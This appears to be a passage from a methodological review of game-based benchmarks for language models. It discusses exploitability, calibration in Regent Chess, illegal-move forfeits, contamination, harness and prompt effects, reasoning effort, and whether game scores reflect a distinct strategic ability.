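Human opponents make a score easier to interpret. CodeClash's ratings gave no sign that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would lose every round of RobotRumble to a human programmer's bot. But people vary, get tired and cost money, and they stop being a useful comparison once every model beats them. Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that programs far beyond human level can be evaluated only against each other.

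Exploitability has a natural zero point and doesn't depend on who else entered. The player with the highest rating can also be the most exploitable. In a league where everyone else plays rock 90% of the time, a player who always chooses paper will finish first, even though that strategy is as exploitable as the game allows. Similarly, the two-player Diplomacy program DORA beat top human players but usually lost to a program trained only to beat it.

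Nobody can calculate a model's exact exploitability in a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Training an opponent to exploit the model gives only a minimum estimate, because a better-trained opponent might win more. Exploitability also describes the worst case, and a model may never meet an opponent who knows its weaknesses that well. A rating better predicts how a model will do against opponents like those it has already played.

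### Winning with a wrong belief

All of these measures are based only on moves or results, but a player can win while being badly wrong about the opponent. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) designed a game to find out how often models misjudge their opponents this badly. The game, Regent Chess, is a chess variant that a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. That piece starts as the king, but from their fourth turn each player can secretly transfer the royal role to another piece. Every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. The software recorded which piece was royal, so Joshi could check the probabilities afterwards.

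Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model that Joshi studied most, captured 62 pieces that it had rated more than 50% likely to be royal, and only one of them was. Joshi also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the piece is royal, 0 if not), so lower is better. If a piece isn't royal, an estimate of 70% scores 0.49 and an estimate of 10% scores 0.01. The model averaged 0.14 on captures, about seven times the 0.02 it would have got by giving every enemy piece the same probability.

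In one game, the model gave one piece a 70% probability of being the royal piece, another 20%, and a third zero. It then captured the third piece for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the royal one, so the model won, and a leaderboard would count this win the same as any other.

Four other configurations, using three more capable models, did better, with 14% to 50% of their confident captures correct. Each figure comes from only 8 to 24 captures, so the results show little more than that the problem isn't confined to one model. Flash-Lite may also be unusually bad, since a separate benchmark ranked it the worst calibrated of 15 models.

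The task was so hard that even a program with full access to the game's internal state didn't reliably beat a uniform guess once the royal piece could move. The model's failure to locate the piece is therefore understandable, but its confidence was unjustified. A player without good evidence should have spread its probabilities widely, so it would rarely have been more than 50% sure.

It is less clear that these beliefs had much effect on the model's play. In 74% of the 91 captures where the model had named at least two candidates that turn, it took a piece it hadn't named. Perhaps it chose its moves on other grounds and made up the probabilities because the prompt asked for them. If so, ignoring them doesn't make a game score a worse measure of the model's playing strength. Errors in the probabilities would still matter to anyone who lets a model act without supervision whenever it reports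 high confidence, the practice Joshi set out to test.

Joshi also argues that a model can track beliefs poorly and still do well on conventional measures. With its extended reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Flash made only legal moves and played about 25 times faster, but only 3.8% of its replies contained a valid set of probabilities. The low percentage is mostly evidence about how well the model follows a format, because a model can have a sensible belief and still fail to write it in the required form.

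Joshi could judge how hard the task was because the opponent was a simple program whose code anyone can read. The code showed that the new royal piece was fairly predictable once a transfer had happened, but the timing of transfers was close to random. Nobody can calculate how well an opponent can be predicted at best when that opponent is another language model. But Joshi's program never considers what the model believes, so the game can't test whether a model predicts an opponent that takes its beliefs into account.

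## Other things that raise or lower a game score

A model can win by capturing the right piece for a mistaken reason. It can also lose without being outplayed, for example by attempting an illegal move.

### Illegal moves

Game Arena's chess harness doesn't list the legal moves, and a model loses after three failed retries. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted retries to see where models lose track of the board. The best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 retries a game against every opponent. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two lowest-rated models, consistently needed more than five and often more than ten.

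In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think memorised openings partly explain this, because a model can play the first moves from memory before the position gets complicated. One common error was leaving the king in check, and a player in check has fewer legal moves to choose from. The number of retries also varied with the opponent's strength, so illegal moves aren't entirely independent of the opponent's play.

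A retry count doesn't show how many games a model forfeits. Suppose each attempt in a 40-move game has a 10% chance of being illegal, independently of the others. The model needs about four retries a game but forfeits about 0.4% of its games. If the chance is 30%, it needs about 17 retries and forfeits 28%. Real errors probably aren't independent, since a model that has misread the board may well misread it again. Forfeits would then be more common for the same number of retries. Rerunning the tournament with the legal moves listed in the prompt would show how much of the weakest models' deficit comes from forfeits.

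GENSTRAT, the set of generated betting games, lists the legal actions. If the software can't read a model's answer, it plays a random legal action instead. Shadarevian and colleagues report that this happened on at most 0.33% of any model's moves, and never for seven of the twelve models. In chess, listing the legal moves would remove part of the game, because players have to keep track of the board.

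The way software reads a model's moves can change its score. In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) tested this with TCG-Bench, a trading card game they designed for language models. Under strict reading, a model must put its move between two tags, or the software plays a random legal move. Under lenient reading, the software uses the last legal move mentioned anywhere in the reply. Against one of the weaker opponents, Qwen3-235B won about 20% of games with strict reading and 33% with lenient reading. The main results use strict reading, so they partly measure how well models follow a format.

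Alrashed and colleagues also conclude that the models they tested play worse than a random player. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the gain from lenient reading, which replaced random moves with the models' own.

### Memorised play

In Game Arena's ordinary chess games, every model favoured the Sicilian Defence, one of the most thoroughly studied openings. A model that knew this opening especially well might get a higher rating than its general chess skill justified. So Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second tournament in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings, with one move by each side already played.

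The ranking hardly changed. The two Gemini models at the top swapped places, but they were within 30 points of each other both times. No model's rating moved by more than 75 points, which is within the margin of error.

So the ranking doesn't depend on one favourite opening. It could still depend on opening knowledge in general, because the 20 positions are among the best documented in chess. A variant such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, would be a harder test. The engine evaluations described earlier suggest that opening knowledge doesn't separate the models, since they were about equal in the opening and diverged later. Memorized openings may even hide differences between models until play moves beyond what they know.

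Researchers can also look for memorisation directly. Fan-made transcripts of *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom video game, are widely available online. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark built from six well-known video games, compared models' output with those transcripts and found that models whose text was closer to them scored higher. After the designers masked the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason about the evidence, the correlation disappeared and the ranking followed the quality of the models' reasoning.

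Alrashed and colleagues deliberately contaminated SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, by training it on 2,000 examples of good play in their card game, mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. They take this as a warning about earlier results in famous games, where training data contain far more than 2,000 examples.

Part of the gain may come from correct formatting, since each example also showed the model how to write down a move. A small model that often gets the format wrong would win more games just by getting it right. People also improve at games by learning from examples of good play. Whether a model's learning from such examples counts as contamination depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure skill at this game or the ability to work out an unfamiliar one.

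### New games and hidden cards

Testing whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game requires games that are absent from its training data. GAMEBENCH used obscure games, but GPT-4 already had information about them. GENSTRAT has a generator that can keep producing new games.

Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised the solution to a game that didn't exist when it was trained, but it can still use general knowledge about bluffing, pot odds and hand strength. They want to measure that kind of transfer. After allowing for complexity, a generated game's similarity to Kuhn or Leduc poker, two small games that researchers have studied for decades, didn't predict how closely its results matched the overall ranking. This suggests that models don't simply treat every generated game as a version of those two.

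Using newly generated games in a test doesn't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of other games from the same generator. The broadest definition of contamination would include this, even if none of the training games appeared in the test.

In a new game, unlike in chess, a model must learn the rules from a rulebook, and GENSTRAT's rulebooks run from about 8,600 to almost 39,000 characters. Llama 3.3 70B did especially badly in games with many possible situations, but more than half of that weakness disappeared when Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for rulebook length. Some of its apparent difficulty with complex games may therefore have come from having to read long documents.

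The rulebooks can also be wrong. Checks found that 34 of the 50 left out or misstated something, such as whether a prize card is random or when a player pays a hidden cost. Later checks also found a serious bug in the game software. These errors seem to have had little effect on the ranking, since reruns with the corrected text and software moved no model by more than one place. Both players in a match read the same rulebook, and each model plays both seats.

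TCG-Bench instead makes its basic rules and software public but keeps the 30 cards used for testing private. The opponent is a program that simulates random continuations of each legal move and picks the move that wins most often. More simulations make it stronger, so the designers can raise the difficulty as models improve. Like StarSkirmish, which uses fixed bots, TCG-Bench is close to a static benchmark.

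Alrashed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cards won't leak. Models have to read the card descriptions to play, and the tests of GPT, Gemini and Grok models ran through their developers' own services, so those companies received the descriptions in the prompts.

If the cards do leak, the designers plan to replace them and expect old and new scores to stay comparable, but their own results give reason to doubt this. Against the same opponent, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards but only 19% with a public set the designers also released. A new private set could shift every score by a similar amount, so the designers would have to retest older models on it before comparing them with newer ones.

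### Harness and prompt

LMGAME-BENCH (2025) isolates the effect of the harness well because its games, which include Tetris, Sokoban and Candy Crush, have no opponent. With only the ordinary game display, 40% of runs failed to beat random play, compared with 13% when a harness described the screen in text and kept notes on earlier moves. On Candy Crush, where random play averaged 117 points, o3 scored 106 without the harness and 647 with it, though each of o3's scores comes from a single run.

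Testing each part of the harness separately shows what each model was missing. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, o4-mini averaged 1.3 with or without the notes and 5.3 with the text description, so its main difficulty was seeing the board. In the number puzzle 2048, where random play scores 100, GPT-4o scored 70 on its own, 73 with the description and 107 with the notes.

*LMGAME-BENCH* reports that o3 wrote the reflections on past play for every model, so o3 may have contributed to a weaker model's score with the harness.

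In a newer study, *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had nine models play ten strategy board games, three players at a time. Each model ran in a harness, the software that manages its tools and memory, and some models used more than one harness. A player's score is the share of opponents it finishes ahead of. Qwen3.8-Max averaged 70% with the Qwen Code harness and 58% with OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well with OpenCode (75.6%) and Codex (75.4%).

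Even the direction of the effect depended on the game. Qwen3.8-Max did 33 points better with Qwen Code in Azul, a tile-laying game, and 33 points worse with it in Ark Nova, a game about building a zoo. Each combination played only 12 matches per game, so luck could explain part of these swings. To reduce the influence of luck, Zhang and colleagues also ran comparisons with the same starting positions, seats and opponents, which again showed that a model can perform differently in different harnesses. They recommend rating the model and its harness together as a single player.

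A prompt can supply part of the strategy. For example, Game Arena's poker prompt, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues developed with professional players, has instructions to play close to equilibrium except when exploiting an opponent. It also has instructions to maximize expected winnings and to justify each action using concepts such as pot odds.

It makes sense for the prompt to state the goal, because a model might otherwise protect its chips or try to be entertaining, and its results would then be a poor measure of how well it can play. But the prompt also tells every model to look for opportunities to leave equilibrium play, and knowing when to do so is a large part of what a poker benchmark might be expected to test. Such help can matter a lot, as it did for GPT-4, which would alternate only when prompted to predict its partner's choice of café. Running the poker tournament again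 with only the goal in the prompt would show which models think of exploiting opponents on their own.

To make the choice of prompt less arbitrary, LMGAME-BENCH used a program to revise each prompt for the best average score across several models. In the game 2048, this reduced the variation in scores between different starting prompts by 34 to 64%. Scores still depend partly on the starting prompt, and a prompt that is best on average can suit some models better than others.

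### Thinking time

Many models let the user choose how long they reason before answering. To test the effect, Shadarevian and colleagues had four models play the same deals against the same opponents at low and high reasoning effort. The table shows how much high effort improved each model's margin over its opponent, in average chips per game.

| Model | Gain from high effort | 95% interval | Pairs of runs |
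|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 | 32 |

All four gains are positive, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if effort made no difference. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is statistically significant, and it was measured on three games. Its narrow interval may be misleading, because three games give little evidence of how much the gain would vary across the other 47.

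If the gains are real, they are large enough to affect the ranking. GPT-6 Astra, first in the GENSTRAT table, is 0.27 chips ahead of the two models tied for fifth. The estimated gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both larger than that.

More thinking can raise or lower a model's score. In TCG-Bench, turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode raised its win rate against the weakest opponent from 46% to 52%, but lowered it from 37% to 30% and from 17% to 11% against the next two levels. Each figure comes from 600 games, so these differences are probably not luck. Alrashed and colleagues suggest that thinking leads to strategies that a skilled player can exploit more easily. But their opponent doesn't analyze how the model plays, so it can't be choosing moves to target weaknesses in those strategies.

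Game Arena uses each company's default settings, which may allow different amounts of thinking, and publishes the cost per turn. Zhang and colleagues also report tokens and cost. These figures let readers see when a model used more computation to get its rating, though they don't make the comparison equal.

### Faults that static benchmarks share

Most of these problems also affect tests without an opponent. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 reasonable ways, varying the order of the options, the prompt format and the method of reading the answer. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%. Four models came first at least once, although two of them took 24 of the 26 first places.

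Scores on programming benchmarks also depend on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with one harness and 34% with another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds that the better harness for one model may be the worse one for another, as with the board games.

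The effect of a harness is usually smaller than in these cases. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, across many agent benchmarks, scores varied 5.2 times as much between models as between harnesses. A harness is therefore unlikely to make a weak model look like a leading one, but it could easily swap two models that are next to each other on a leaderboard.

Errors in following the rules do more damage in games than on static benchmarks. A model with a 1% chance of giving an unusable answer loses about 1% of its marks on a mathematics test. If it has a 1% chance of failing all four attempts at each chess move, it forfeits about a third of its 40-move games, however well it played until then. The forfeit also raises the opponent's rating, whereas one model's formatting errors on a static benchmark never improve another model's score. In MindGames' Secret Mafia, such errors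 may have helped decide the ranking.

Mistakes in the test itself do less harm in games. A wrong answer key gives every model a lower score than it should get. When a game's rulebook is wrong, both players are handicapped, so much of the effect cancels out if the score is the difference between them, unless one model handles the mistake better.

Memorisation affects mathematics and chess scores differently. A model that has memorised the answer to a mathematics problem can get full marks on it without reasoning, but the maintainers can replace the problem. In chess, memorised moves help only until the game reaches a position that nobody has recorded, which happens soon. Memorised general advice about chess stays useful for the whole game, and new positions will not make it out of date.

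## Whether game results reveal a separate ability

Game scores might add nothing to a mathematics score even if the benchmark lists the legal moves, uses games that no model has seen and gives every model the same thinking time. A model that is good at everything would score highest on both. To find out whether games measure a separate ability, researchers have to compare many models' scores on many tests, as psychologists do with human intelligence tests.

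If strategic reasoning is a separate ability, models that play one strategic game well should also play others well, even when the games look quite different. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Mathematics and programming scores should also leave part of the game results unexplained, which psychologists call discriminant validity.

Most of the evidence below consists of rank correlations. To compare two rankings of n models, take the difference d between each model's two ranks and compute

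ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a small test of this kind that doesn't use games. It adapts three psychological tests for language models and compares each with an outside benchmark that should need the same ability. Scores on a picture-pattern test correlated at 0.87 with scores on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but at only 0.09 with the average of eleven ordinary benchmarks. A test of a separate ability should produce this pattern, although the comparison with ARC-AGI-2 covers just six models. The other two tests correlated with their outside benchmarks at 0.43 and 0.24, and with ten models neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Haznitrama and colleagues think this is because the outside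 benchmarks were less demanding. It's also possible that the tests and benchmarks measure different things despite their similar descriptions.

### One factor behind ten benchmarks

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different tests go together. With a single factor g, a model's standardised score on benchmark j is

xⱼ = λⱼ g + eⱼ.

The loading λⱼ is the correlation between benchmark j and the factor, and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If the e terms are uncorrelated across benchmarks, benchmarks i and j should correlate at λᵢλⱼ.

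Haznitrama and colleagues applied this method to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and a standard check against random data supported keeping only one factor. The loadings were 0.93 for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, 0.87 for the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, the lowest of the ten. The mathematics and programming scores should therefore correlate at about 0.87 × 0.93 = 0.81. Since scores in two such different subjects correlate this strongly, game scores probably correlate with them too.

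However, none of the ten benchmarks is a game against an opponent. This analysis could not have found a factor for strategic reasoning, because no two of the tests depend on it. Adding one game would not be enough, since anything specific to that game would fall within the variation in its scores that the shared factors don't explain.

The models also differ greatly in size and age. Large, recent models outscore small, old ones on nearly everything, and that alone can produce a strong general factor. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren of different ages because both increase with age. A general factor across 156 models therefore doesn't show that mathematics and programming use the same mechanism, or that the scores would correlate as strongly among models of similar strength.

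*LMGAME-BENCH* compares games with ordinary benchmarks. Across 13 models, mathematics and programming scores aligned most closely with results in long puzzle games such as Sokoban and Tetris, while language scores aligned with results in the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*. The paper concludes that each game requires a different combination of abilities that other benchmarks test separately. But these games have no opponent, so the result concerns planning and provides little evidence about strategic reasoning.

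Training experiments are another way to look for overlap, since two tasks probably have something in common if practice at one improves the other. *LMGAME-BENCH* reports that reinforcement learning on Sokoban or Tetris also improved results in other games, in a block-stacking problem and on a simulated shopping site, but none of these tasks has an opponent. Even if training on poker improved a model's mathematics, the model might just have learned to check its work or finish its answers in the right format. Researchers could test this by training a second copy of the model for the same length of time on a version of the game without an opponent.

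Li and colleagues' war game does have an opponent, and general reasoning seems to matter a lot there too. With unlimited time, Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its pairings and rated 269 Elo points above Kimi-K2-Instruct, a version of the same model without the training in long reasoning. Such training also helps with mathematics and programming.

### A ranking that carries over to new games

The best evidence that games test a shared ability of their own comes from GENSTRAT, the set of 50 generated betting games. Shadarevian and colleagues used the model ranking from those games to predict results in others. For ten new betting games, they fixed their predictions before any matches were played and got a rank correlation of 0.96. For ten generated card games without betting, the correlation was 0.83.

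They then built six games of quite different kinds, which ten models played.

| Game | What it involves | Rank correlation with the 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Secret objectives, stealing cards, accusations | 0.88 |
| Market Salad | Choosing cards from a shared market | 0.66 |
| Declare Race | Bluffing about when to end the game | 0.84 |
| Board game | Hidden areas and secret goals on a hexagonal board | 0.79 |
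| Market | Repeated competition between products | 0.78 |
| Bargaining | A contract with four issues and private values | 0.82 |
| Average of all six | | 0.95 |

Each game's ranking comes from only 30 to 36 pairs of matches, so luck probably explains some of the differences between games. Averaging removes much of the effect of luck, which helps explain why the last figure is the highest.

The market and bargaining games are not zero-sum, so the ranking isn't limited to pure conflict. But in bargaining, the ranking predicted how much a model earned for itself (0.82) better than how much value the two players created together (0.54).

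This is good evidence of convergent validity. To test whether general ability could explain it, Shadarevian and colleagues used LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores x and y agree after removing what a third score z predicts about each:

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

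Here x is the ranking from the 50 games, y the ranking from the six new games and z the LMArena ranking. The two game rankings correlate at 0.95, and each correlates with LMArena at 0.72, based on the published scores. The partial correlation is therefore (0.95 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.90. If both game rankings had correlated with LMArena at 0.97, the partial correlation would have been about 0.15.

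Two models with the same LMArena score can differ at betting games, and that difference predicts how they will do in a market or a negotiation. The 95% interval for this relationship, based on ten models, runs from 0.34 to 1.00. The analysis that Shadarevian and colleagues had preplanned used only the three games complete at the time and gave an estimate of 0.98, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.00.

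Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, account for much of the result. GPT-6 Astra came first of the ten in the new games but fifth on LMArena, while Claude Fable 5.1 came fifth in the games and first on LMArena. Without them, the partial correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.69 for the other eight models.

A more basic problem is that LMArena measures which answers people like. Controlling for it doesn't control for mathematical or programming ability, and controls for general ability only as far as people's votes reflect it. Suppose there is no separate game ability, and a single factor correlates at 0.975 with both game rankings and at 0.74 with LMArena. The two game rankings would then correlate at 0.975² = 0.95, and each would correlate with LMArena at 0.975 × 0.74 = 0.72, as they do in the data. We would therefore see the same partial correlation of 0.90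 if games were just a more accurate measure of general ability than votes are.

Three correlations can't settle which explanation is right, but mathematics scores for the same models would help. If AIME's loading were 0.87, as it was among the 156 models, the single-factor explanation would predict a correlation of about 0.85 between AIME and the game rankings. A much lower correlation would be evidence for a separate game factor, provided that AIME still correlated strongly with other static benchmarks.

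### Planning, uncertainty and opponents

If the betting games do measure something separate, the games that best distinguish strong models from weak ones may show what it is. Shadarevian and colleagues measured five properties of each game by having simple programs play it:

- State space is the number of different situations that players reach in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- Temporal contingency is how much the comparison between actions depends on how the rest of the deal goes.
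- Opponent dependence is how much that comparison changes from one opponent to another, after averaging over the cards and the player's own later choices.
- Information is how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account.
- Precision is the cost of choosing a slightly wrong action.

Temporal contingency mattered most. For example, a player can raise or check, and the deal can continue in two equally likely ways.

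| Action | Payoff if the deal goes well | Payoff if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | 4 | −2 |
| Check | 1 | 1 |

Both actions average 1, so neither is better overall. The variance of the four payoffs is 4.5. Half of it, 2.25, comes from one future being better than the other whatever the player does. The other half comes from raising being better in one future and checking being better in the other. Temporal contingency is the share of the variance that comes from this second source, here 0.5. If raising earned exactly 2 more than checking in both futures, temporal contingency would be 0, because the player could choose without knowing which future was coming.

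The gap between the top six models and the weakest three was 1.89 chips a game larger in the third of games with the most temporal contingency than in the third with the least. The gap also grew with state space, by 1.73 chips, but shrank with opponent dependence. Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that the frontier models' lead comes from games where the best action depends on how the deal unfolds.

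That suggests the distinctive part of these scores is planning under uncertainty. But a game can have high temporal contingency without needing planning, because the possible futures also differ in the unseen cards, including the opponent's hand, and in how the opponent will play. Shadarevian and colleagues give the example of a player who must guess the result of a hidden coin toss. The game has only one move, so there is nothing to plan, yet its temporal contingency is 1, the maximum.

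Opponents may matter more than the shrinking gap suggests, because games with high opponent dependence tended to have small state spaces (correlation −0.50), and models differ less in small games anyway. A regression on all five properties together adjusts for this. Each figure is the change in a model's strength, in chips per game, for an increase of one standard deviation in one property.

| Model | Temporal contingency | Opponent dependence |
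|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.37 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.37 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.32 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.63 | −0.07 |

Strong and weak models differ clearly on temporal contingency. The table contains no evidence that strong models lose their advantage on opponent dependence once the other properties are taken into account.

The games may also reward reading opponents too little to show which models are good at it. In every game, choosing the best action against a particular simulated opponent, instead of the best action against all of them on average, changed the result at a typical decision by at most 0.05 standard deviations of the payoff.

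Models may have more to gain from real opponents than from the simulated ones, because the simulated opponents choose their moves with random probabilities and so may differ from each other less than real players do. As described earlier, models did gain from being told a strategy that another language model had written.

Part of the gap between strong and weak models comes mostly from the weak models misjudging how good their cards are, and has little to do with planning or opponents. Deals with weak hands accounted for 56% of what the three weakest models lost relative to the top six, and the single mistake that lost them the most was calling a bet with such a hand.

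### Games that disagree

In Game Arena, by contrast, ten models played both the chess and poker tournaments, and their rankings in the two correlate at only 0.16. GPT-5.2 won the poker tournament but came fourth in chess. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that a model's strength is "not consistent across games" and that strategic play has many facets.

The two Gemini models led both chess and Werewolf but not poker, which counts against a single strategic ability that decides results in every game. The results also don't support a simple division between planning and reasoning about opponents. If that were the main division, results in poker and Werewolf should be more similar to each other than to results in chess, because both games hide information.

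Frequent folding may explain much of the Gemini models' poor poker results. When the opponent opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded 44% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 34%, the two highest rates in the tournament. GPT-5.2 folded only 8% of the time. With two players at the table, a player who folds that often gives away many small pots. A model could do this because it misjudges its opponents, or because it learned from advice for larger tables, where folding more often is correct.

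GENSTRAT's games agree much more closely than Game Arena's, probably in part because GENSTRAT includes some much weaker models. When models differ greatly in overall strength, almost any reasonable game will rank them similarly. Among the five strongest models that played the six new games, the correlation with the original ranking drops from 0.95 to 0.70, and with only five models, even 0.70 could be due to chance.

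GENSTRAT's own results are also less consistent across games when its weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, is excluded. With all twelve models, the variance from models doing unusually well or badly in particular games was 34% as large as the variance in overall strength. Without Llama 3.3 70B it was 65%, though the interval is wide, from 14% to 131%. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first in the new board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three new card games.

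GENSTRAT's games, including the six new ones, also share a format. They all run on the same software, and models have to learn each one from a written rulebook, so a model that reads long rulebooks carefully would do well in all of them. Agreement between tests is more convincing when their formats differ, as they do in Game Arena, where a model has to keep track of legal moves in chess without having to learn the rules, and has to hold a conversation in Werewolf.

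The format of a game can strongly affect how models rank. Li and colleagues ran a war game in turn-based and real-time versions, and the rankings of the nine models that appear in both sets of results correlate at about −0.07. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first in the turn-based version but 17th of 18 in real time because it took too long to answer. GLM-4.6 came first in real time, partly because it ran on highly optimised servers. Li and colleagues argue that skill at isolated reasoning tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to play against an opponent, but their experiment compares two versions of one game and doesn't include the same models' scores on static benchmarks.

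Plomecka and colleagues try to describe the separate skills directly. They build a profile of each model's skills by combining its game results with AI researchers' ratings of what each game demands. Between 3 and 15 researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 on six kinds of demand, and their agreement was fairly good (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

A model can win a highly social game without reasoning socially, so its profile may include a skill it didn't use. Researchers could check the profiles by comparing model rankings across games. The rankings should be more similar for two games that both score high on social reasoning than for two games with different demands.

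### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares models with equal mathematics and programming scores on games that differ only in how much the opponent matters. Without such a comparison, strategic reasoning is hard to distinguish from general ability, planning or familiarity with a particular game.

One way to run the comparison would be to take a single card game, keep the rules, cards and number of decisions the same, and change only the opponent. In the easiest version, the opponent is a program with a fixed strategy that the prompt describes in full, as in GENSTRAT's test with written strategies. In the next version, the same program plays many deals, but the model has to discover its strategy. In the hardest, the opponent is also studying the model's play and adjusting its own.

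Researchers would then check whether any models did better in the hardest version than expected from their mathematics scores, programming scores and results in the easiest version. If some did, researchers would repeat the experiment with a board game and a negotiation. A general ability to reason about opponents should give the same models an advantage in all three experiments. If different models had the advantage each time, it would more likely come from knowing a particular game.

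The static benchmarks would need to be hard enough to show differences in ability between the models. If two models both score 98% on a mathematics test, one may still be stronger, and it could then appear to have a special talent for games.

The study would also need many more than ten models. With ten models and one score held fixed, a partial correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, which includes zero. With 39 models, the number on the Unified Leaderboard, and three scores held fixed, the interval would be about 0.2 to 0.7. This calculation assumes the models are independent, but models from one company may share much of their training. That may not have mattered much in GENSTRAT, where models from the same company, given identical prompts, chose the same action no more often than other models did.
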